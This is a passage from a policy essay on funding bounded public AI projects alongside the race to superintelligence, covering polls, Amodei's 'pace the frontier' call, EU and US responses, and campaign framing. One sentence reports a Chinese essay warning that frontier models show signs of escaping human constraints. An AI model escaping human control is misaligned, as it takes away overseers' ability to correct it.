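The political argument against bounded projects follows from Aschenbrenner's argument. If superintelligence brought a decisive advantage, a race project would win funding over a modest one in every budget. The race project might also absorb the modest one. In an emergency, a government would want a public laboratory with a secure site, a large computer and 3,000 staff, and few of the mandates described here would stop the government from taking it over.

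There are several objections to the argument that a race for decisive advantage would draw money away from bounded projects. Most bounded projects cost too little for cancelling them to help much. The money from Grimm's programme would fund an American race project for only an hour and eleven minutes at the companies' rate of spending. Health and science ministries also have their own budgets and supporters, and governments kept funding hospitals and particle physics throughout the Cold War. In the United States, private investors are already paying for the race, so the Treasury doesn't have to choose between it and bounded projects. The argument also persuades only politicians who believe in a decisive advantage strongly enough to act on it.

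A project's risk of being absorbed depends mainly on what it owns. An AI company would have many uses for 200,000 superchips but none for a sewage-testing network. The projects best equipped to keep up with the companies are therefore also the most tempting to take over, which is another reason for projects to rent chips rather than own them.

### What voters want

*Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) reports a survey of 3,128 American adults that Gallup conducted in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that favours American leadership in technology. When asked to choose, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Yet roughly four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than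 other countries.

That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superhuman AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that a combined 64% thought superhuman AI should either wait until it was proven safe and controllable or never be built. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

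These poll answers count against the idea that the public demands a race whatever the consequences. They are weaker evidence of support for bounded projects, because neither question asked people to pay for one. Gallup also asked people to choose between safety and speed, whereas an opponent would describe the choice as one between safety and losing to China. Delay also won Vitalik Buterin's online polls, but his followers are an unusual group. Even when most people hold an opinion, politicians can safely ignore it if few people vote on it.

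### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to "pace the frontier" by improving their models more slowly. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and an exemption from American competition law so that the companies could coordinate. According to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely.

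Ursula von der Leyen used the phrase four days later in her speech to the European Parliament. She promised talks with the leading laboratories but, as Stanciuc notes, gave no date and named no companies.

Von der Leyen's critics objected for different reasons. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute told Soares and Jahangir that she disliked hearing a company's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening its digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness about the risks, but wanted clear red lines and an answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system was under human control. Some members of the European Parliament doubted that Europe could do much, since most leading developers are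 elsewhere (Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026)).

When the European Parliament debated AI in October, members broadly supported international cooperation, including with the United States and China. Several compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons. They disagreed about rules within the EU, where the Commission defended its decision to withdraw a law on AI liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

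Bounded projects would benefit directly if the companies did slow down. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to 7.2, a project a year behind would trail by a factor of about 3 instead of 10. So far the call has produced only a promised meeting, and by November von der Leyen was asking for money for European frontier models. The call does show that a European leader can talk about slowing down without political disaster, though she hasn't yet had to give anything up for it.

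### Signs from Washington and Beijing

American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Six of them have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Trump evidently thinks some safeguards are compatible with racing. But the commitments are voluntary, cover how companies manage risk rather than how capable their models may become, and fund no public project.

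Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill reaches much too far. In November Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress, covering recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This suggests that even strong supporters of limits are looking for a smaller measure that might pass.

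A country that fears a rival wants to know whether the rival is also afraid of advanced AI. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) on LessWrong, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

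We can't tell from one essay what Chinese leaders will do, and a government that is behind has an interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. But Aschenbrenner's case assumes that Beijing will race as hard as it can once it understands the stakes. The essay's appearance in that journal suggests that at least some people near the top understand the stakes and have drawn a different conclusion. As the example for MAGIC showed, that kind of fear makes a government more likely to keep an agreement.

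The events of autumn 2026 weaken the claim that fear of a rival drives out every other concern. But nearly all of this support is for limits on companies or for talks between governments, so a minister proposing a bounded laboratory could count on little of it.

### Selling a limited project in the language of the race

The AI race has helped the largest programmes described here win support. Trump's order for Genesis uses the language of a race, and Emmanuel Macron, speaking at the conference where EFAI began, promised to win. In November the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the economist Philippe Aghion and the heads of two European AI companies asked the EU to reserve money for AI in its 2028–2034 budget. Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026) reported the appeal as a warning that time to compete was running out.

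Projects with a plainer pitch, such as DARPA's contest and Safeguarded AI, have received much less money than those presented as part of a race. The pattern is loose, because supercomputers cost more than prizes however they are pitched. Still, it would be naive to tell ministers that presenting a project as part of a race does nothing to attract funding.

Officials who won their budget by promising to beat China will have to explain a year later why China's model is better, and they won't be able to do that by pointing to a cheaper battery material. They will be tempted to move money towards whatever narrows the gap and to stop publishing results that a competitor could use. A broad mandate like that of Genesis allows both.

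Presenting a project as a race does less damage when the race sets the deadline and the mandate sets the aim. The congressional commission's "Quantum First" goal did this by naming three fields and the year 2030. A cyber programme can likewise be presented as a race against criminals to repair the 50 most common patient-record systems, which ends when hospitals have installed the repairs. Drafters can check that a slogan would stop justifying spending once the project had delivered everything in its mandate, which is true of "before attackers do" but not of "ahead of China".

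Some reasons for spending don't depend on a rival, such as epidemics and, for Europeans, the loss of access in June. Supporters who want both money and limits would do well to put the limits in the statute while enthusiasm lasts, because auditors will check the statute every year, long after the finance ministry has read the speech.

### Running both at once

Many people who support bounded projects don't expect them to replace the race to superintelligence. They think a country can have a virus detection network and a laboratory for provably safe software while several companies continue that race. This already describes the United States fairly well, and it greatly weakens the argument about decisive advantage, since the country stays in the race.

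In that case, supporters can't promise that a project will slow the AI race, so they have to justify its funding by the software flaws it repairs or the outbreaks it detects. DARPA's contest did reasonably well by that standard, which doesn't require showing that it made OpenAI more careful.

Bounded state projects still compete with AI companies for people and chips. A government can buy more computing, but it can't quickly produce more engineers who understand both power grids and machine learning, and companies can pay those engineers far more. A public project that lets people publish and see their work used in hospitals will attract some of them, but it probably won't be able to recruit enough people if it needs hundreds of the world's best model builders.

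Bounded projects can also help developers racing to build more capable AI. ARIA's proof tools might do so, and firms inside Genesis learn from working with federal data. That may be worth accepting when the public benefit is large, but funders should count it as a drawback. Work on installing repairs, filtering air or sampling aircraft wastewater does almost nothing to make the next model more capable.
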